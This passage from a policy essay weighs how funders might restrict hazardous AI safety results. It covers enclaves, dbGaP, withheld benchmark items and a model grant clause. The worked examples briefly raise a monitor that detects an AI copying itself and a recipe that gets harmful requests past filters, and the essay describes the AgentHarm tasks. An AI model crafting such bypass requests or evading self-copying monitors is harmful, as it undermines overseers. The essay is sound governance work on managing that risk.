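Approved dbGaP users can keep copies of the data, so NIH depends on the security of hundreds of institutions. A secure enclave avoids this dependence by keeping the data on the owner's computers. Researchers log in or visit to work with the data, and staff check whatever the researchers want to take away.

Many enclaves follow the Five Safes, a set of questions that staff at Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. The questions are whether the project is an appropriate use (safe projects), whether the researchers will follow the rules (safe people), whether the place prevents misuse (safe settings), how much the data could reveal (safe data), and whether the results disclose anything (safe outputs). Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, a fairly revealing dataset may be acceptable if trained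 people use it on a machine with no internet connection and staff read every table before it leaves the enclave.

The US Census Bureau's research data centres use the same approach with heavier penalties. A researcher submits a project proposal, the agencies that own the data decide whether to approve it, and the researcher takes a lifelong oath to protect the information. Breaking the oath can bring five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Only results that pass a disclosure check leave the centre.

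An enclave would suit a hazardous test set well, because a developer could send in a model and staff could run the test and release only the score. It suits a hazardous method less well, because a researcher who reads the method can remember it. Outputs are also harder to check in AI than in statistics, where a clerk can see that a table cell describes only two people. Nobody can tell what a model has memorised by looking at its few billion weights.

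The US government's National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that the NSF launched in January 2024, gives researchers computing power, data and models. It includes a secure enclave, led by NIH and the Department of Energy, for work that needs private or otherwise protected data, such as medical records. A funder could ask to use the same machines for hazardous safety results, but the project reviewers would need different expertise, because a privacy officer is not trained to judge whether an attack on an AI system is new.

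### Partial release in AI safety

AI safety researchers have mostly controlled access informally, by deciding for themselves which parts of a project to publish. Three projects divided their material differently.

Besides holding back 122 of the WMDP questions, Li and colleagues restricted some of the texts they used to remove hazardous knowledge from models. Anyone could download the cybersecurity texts, but researchers had to request the collection of biology papers. Most of those papers were already public, so the team was controlling access to the selection, which matters if the worry is Bostrom's attention hazard. No public agency made these decisions, though the team had to comply with export-control law.

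*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks (440 with variations), such as fraud and harassment, to test whether AI systems that can use software tools will carry them out. The tools are simulated, so a model that obeys does no damage, which made the tasks much safer to publish. The researchers still kept some tasks private so that they could check later whether models had trained on the public ones. They also added a licence term that forbids any use except improving the safety and security of AI, which may restrain a company with lawyers but is unlikely to stop a fraudster.

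In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers withheld dangerous knowledge from their models and published the model files. They filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remainder. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. They could still use the dangerous information if a user typed it into the prompt.

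Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute co-wrote both *AgentHarm* and *Deep Ignorance*, so people who test models for a government presumably had a say in what to publish. Co-authorship is quicker than a review clause and involves experts directly in the decision. But it would work for the roughly 60 projects of the Alignment Project only if the institute's research sponsors did the same for each, and it leaves no record that an outsider could question.

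### Who decides, and on what record

A proposal of July 2026 would supply the missing record. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, sets out a code of practice for safety research in which publication is the default and any restriction needs a documented decision. Material can sit at one of four levels:

| Level | What happens to the material |
|---|---|
| L0 | Public |
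| L1 | Public, with the dangerous details removed and the reason logged |
| L2 | Shared with vetted outsiders, such as teams that repeat or attack the work |
| L3 | Held back for now, with its existence and the reason published at once |

A committee meets for each restriction, with at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert in the subject. For claims that someone will use to justify deploying a system, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes, like the ethics boards that approve medical experiments. The members must write down who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether a milder measure would do, which level applies, and when they will review the decision. Any missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction.

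The committee then signs a public log entry that gives the level, the kind of material withheld and the date of the next review. Outsiders can challenge the restriction, the choice of committee members, or a restriction kept past its review date. A new committee hears the challenge, and at least half its members must be new to the case.

Navaie's procedure would fix several faults in the funding terms described earlier. UKRI, for example, would have to give reasons for waiving the 2024 openness condition, and everyone would know that a restriction existed. But the procedure sets no deadline for the committee and no voting rule, and a restriction does not lapse when its review date passes, so somebody has to notice and complain.

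The lead researcher's seat is a more serious problem. In the earlier model, each person misjudges a harmful result about 16% of the time, so three members voting by majority would publish a harmful result about 7% of the time. If the lead researcher always votes to publish, the other two must both vote against publication to stop it, and the figure rises to 29%. A lead researcher who always wants secrecy, perhaps to stay ahead of rivals, would bias the vote the other way. It would be better for the lead researcher to explain the case and then leave the room.

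The committee also meets only when somebody proposes a restriction. A researcher who sees no danger in a result can publish it without the committee's review, so the procedure prevents needless secrecy much better than it prevents careless release.

Navaie has tested parts of the code but not the committee. Two people scored three papers against the code's principles and agreed on 83% of 24 scores, which suggests that readers can apply the scoring rules consistently. Navaie describes the code as a proposal that is not yet a validated intervention.

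The table compares the arrangements, with Navaie's procedure as written.

| Arrangement | Who applies | Who decides | What they sign | What leaves | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence prepublication review | Contractor | Contracting officer | The contract | Whatever the officer approves | Contract remedies |
| Controlled unclassified information | Recipient needs a lawful government purpose | Agency that labels it | Usually a contract | Copies, to people entitled to them | Contract remedies; settlements for false assurances |
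| dbGaP | Senior researcher, with the university | Committee of federal employees | One-year agreement | Copies to approved users; findings | Loss of access to NIH's controlled genetic data |
| Census research data centres | Researcher with a project | Agencies that own the data | Lifelong oath | Results that pass a check | Up to five years in prison and $250,000 |
| WMDP biology texts | Anyone, by request | The research team | Terms of the request | Copies | Little beyond reputation |
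| Navaie's procedure | Whoever wants a restriction | Committee of three or more | Five-part reasons and a public log | Depends on the level | Reputation |

### Delay, unequal access, leaks and weaker checking

Paperwork seems to cause little of the delay. NIH estimates, from simulations, that a researcher needs 45 minutes to complete a dbGaP application and the university's official needs 30. It does not report how long the committees take. Security requirements can take far longer to meet. According to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025), a medical research institute in North Carolina had to pause access to dbGaP in October 2025 while it worked through the 110 controls. By then, the rules had been in force for nine months and the institute had already begun the work.

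The standard may also put people off applying. NIH's estimate of the total time spent on dbGaP forms fell from 158,776 hours a year to 9,784, which NIH attributes to fewer applicants and fewer requests from each. But a sixteenfold drop probably also reflects a change in how NIH counts, so it is poor evidence of how many researchers gave up.

Access is unequal because a university with a large computing department can meet 110 requirements more easily than a small charity, and many AI safety groups are small charities. In 2025 NIH also barred institutions in countries of concern, including China and Russia, from its controlled data. That December, NIH (2025) proposed combining all its controlled-access rules into one policy. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, replied that many independent repositories would probably fail to meet the new requirements, especially the limits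 on foreign sharing, and asked for money to expand NIH's own storage and review capacity.

Limits on foreign access have a particular drawback for AI safety, because a Chinese company that never sees a safety method cannot use it, and an accident with its systems could hurt people anywhere. The best response so far is to restrict less. AMIA, an association of specialists in medical computing, urged NIH to base controls on the risk in each context rather than on the type of data. A safety funder could follow that advice by applying 110 requirements to a working attack on a power network and only a simple signed agreement to a list of prompts that developers have already blocked.

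The main objection to copying files to approved people is that a single careless or hostile person can leak them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied individually and accepted a non-commercial licence. Within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download, and Meta could not get them back. If, for illustration, each approved user has a 0.5% chance of leaking a file in a year, the chance of a leak that year is about 5% for a group of 10 and 39% for a group of 100. The risk rises much less with group size when files stay in an enclave that releases only scores.

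Material that looks safe to release can also turn out to be unsafe. In 2008 geneticists showed that they could use summary figures from a pooled DNA sample to tell whether a particular person's DNA was in it. NIH had published such summaries openly and moved them behind controlled access within days. A funder that publishes a redacted safety paper takes a similar risk, because a later method might let readers work out what was removed.

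Restricting a result also means that fewer people look for its mistakes. How much this matters depends on how much checking open publication produces, which may be very little for safety research. In a pilot, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found no independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of the central claim in any of them. The sample is tiny, one person scored it, and the true share of papers with such checks could be as high as 28%. Still, a funder who shares a result with two paid teams, on condition that they try to break it, may get more scrutiny than one who only posts it online. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5 to 10% of their safety budgets for such attempts.

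OpenSAFELY, a British system for research on patient records, shows that a closed system can still be partly open. Researchers write their programs using dummy data, and the system runs them on the real records. The public can read the code and a log of every run, so outsiders can see exactly what researchers did, though they cannot repeat the analysis.

### A model clause

The following draft could go into a grant agreement. It makes publication the default and uses the parts of these arrangements that seem to work.

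1. The grantee will publish the papers, data and code that others need to check and use the funded results, within six months of completing them. Code will carry an open-source licence. This duty lasts until two years after the final payment.
2. If the grantee or the funder can describe a specific way in which part of a result would help someone cause serious harm, either may ask to hold that part back. The grantee will then wait up to 30 days for a decision. For projects that the funder marked as sensitive at the start, the grantee will send the funder a draft 10 working days before publication.
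3. Three people will decide by majority: one expert from the funder and two from outside, none with a stake in the project. They will state in writing who could misuse the material, what it adds to what those people can already get, whether anyone can repair the weakness first, and whether publishing the rest would be enough. If they miss the deadline, the grantee may publish.
4. A restriction covers only the dangerous part and ends after six months. The panel may renew it by a fresh vote with at least one new member.
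5. Within 10 working days the funder will publish the kind of material withheld, the general reason, the panel's names and the end date.
6. Researchers may apply to use the withheld part under one standard agreement, and the funder will answer within 20 working days.
7. Either side may appeal to three new people. The funder will pay the extra costs of a restriction and will not count it against later applications.
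8. The funder will keep the last 10% of the grant until the grantee has published or obtained a restriction. A grantee who releases restricted material may have to repay part of the grant and may lose eligibility for two years.

Item 4 sets an automatic end date to avoid the open-ended secrecy of the wartime patent orders. The payment in item 8 gives the funder influence late in the grant, which DSIT lacks. NSDD-189 would prevent American agencies from using the whole clause, but they could still let the grantee ask for a restriction, and they could make the panel's advice voluntary, as the NSA's reviews of cryptography papers were.

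Suppose a mathematician proves that a monitor with certain properties will detect every attempt by an AI system to copy itself. The clause is easy to apply here. The grantee publishes the full proof because it helps defenders, nobody can describe a specific harm it would cause, and removing a step would make it impossible to check.

A harder case is a proof that no filter of a certain type can block every harmful request, if it includes a recipe for building a request that gets through. The panel could publish the theorem and withhold the recipe while developers change their filters. If the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, a panel member could run the check and publish the result beside the exact statement of the theorem. Readers would have to trust that person's word that the check succeeded, but they would have to take much more on trust with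 a secret experiment.

*A test set.* Suppose the grantee writes 2,000 questions to measure dangerous knowledge of chemistry. The panel can hold back the few that reveal too much, as Li and colleagues did. But the grantee also needs to keep some harmless questions private to guard against contamination, and item 2 allows a restriction only for serious harm. Item 4 makes this worse by releasing the private questions after six months, when they are still in use. So the clause fails this test and needs another item:

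9. The grantee may keep up to half of a test set private while the test is in use, without asking the panel, if an independent body holds a copy and will run it on any model that a developer or researcher submits. The grantee will publish the private part when it retires the test.

The upper limit is high because a score based on few private questions is unreliable. With 600 private questions, the score of a model that gets about half right has a margin of error of 4 percentage points. With 60, the margin is 13 points, which is too wide to show whether a safeguard has worked.

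Suppose the grantee builds a program that finds security flaws, and it has found three in software that hospitals use. The panel should withhold the program as well as the flaws until the hospitals' suppliers have repaired them, since anyone could run the program and find them again. Six months should usually be enough. The panel should not renew the restriction just because the program can still find flaws in other software, since that will always be true. After the repairs, the panel should consider how much the program adds to existing tools.

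The filter trained on 10,000 dangerous prompts is a harder case. If the panel has restricted the prompts, it should ask the grantee to test whether the filter can reproduce them. If the filter cannot, the grantee can publish it. Otherwise, the grantee could run the filter on its own server, so that users send in text and receive only a verdict. Users would depend on a small research group to keep the server running, so the panel should also ask whether the grantee could retrain the filter on prompts that developers have already blocked and publish that version instead.
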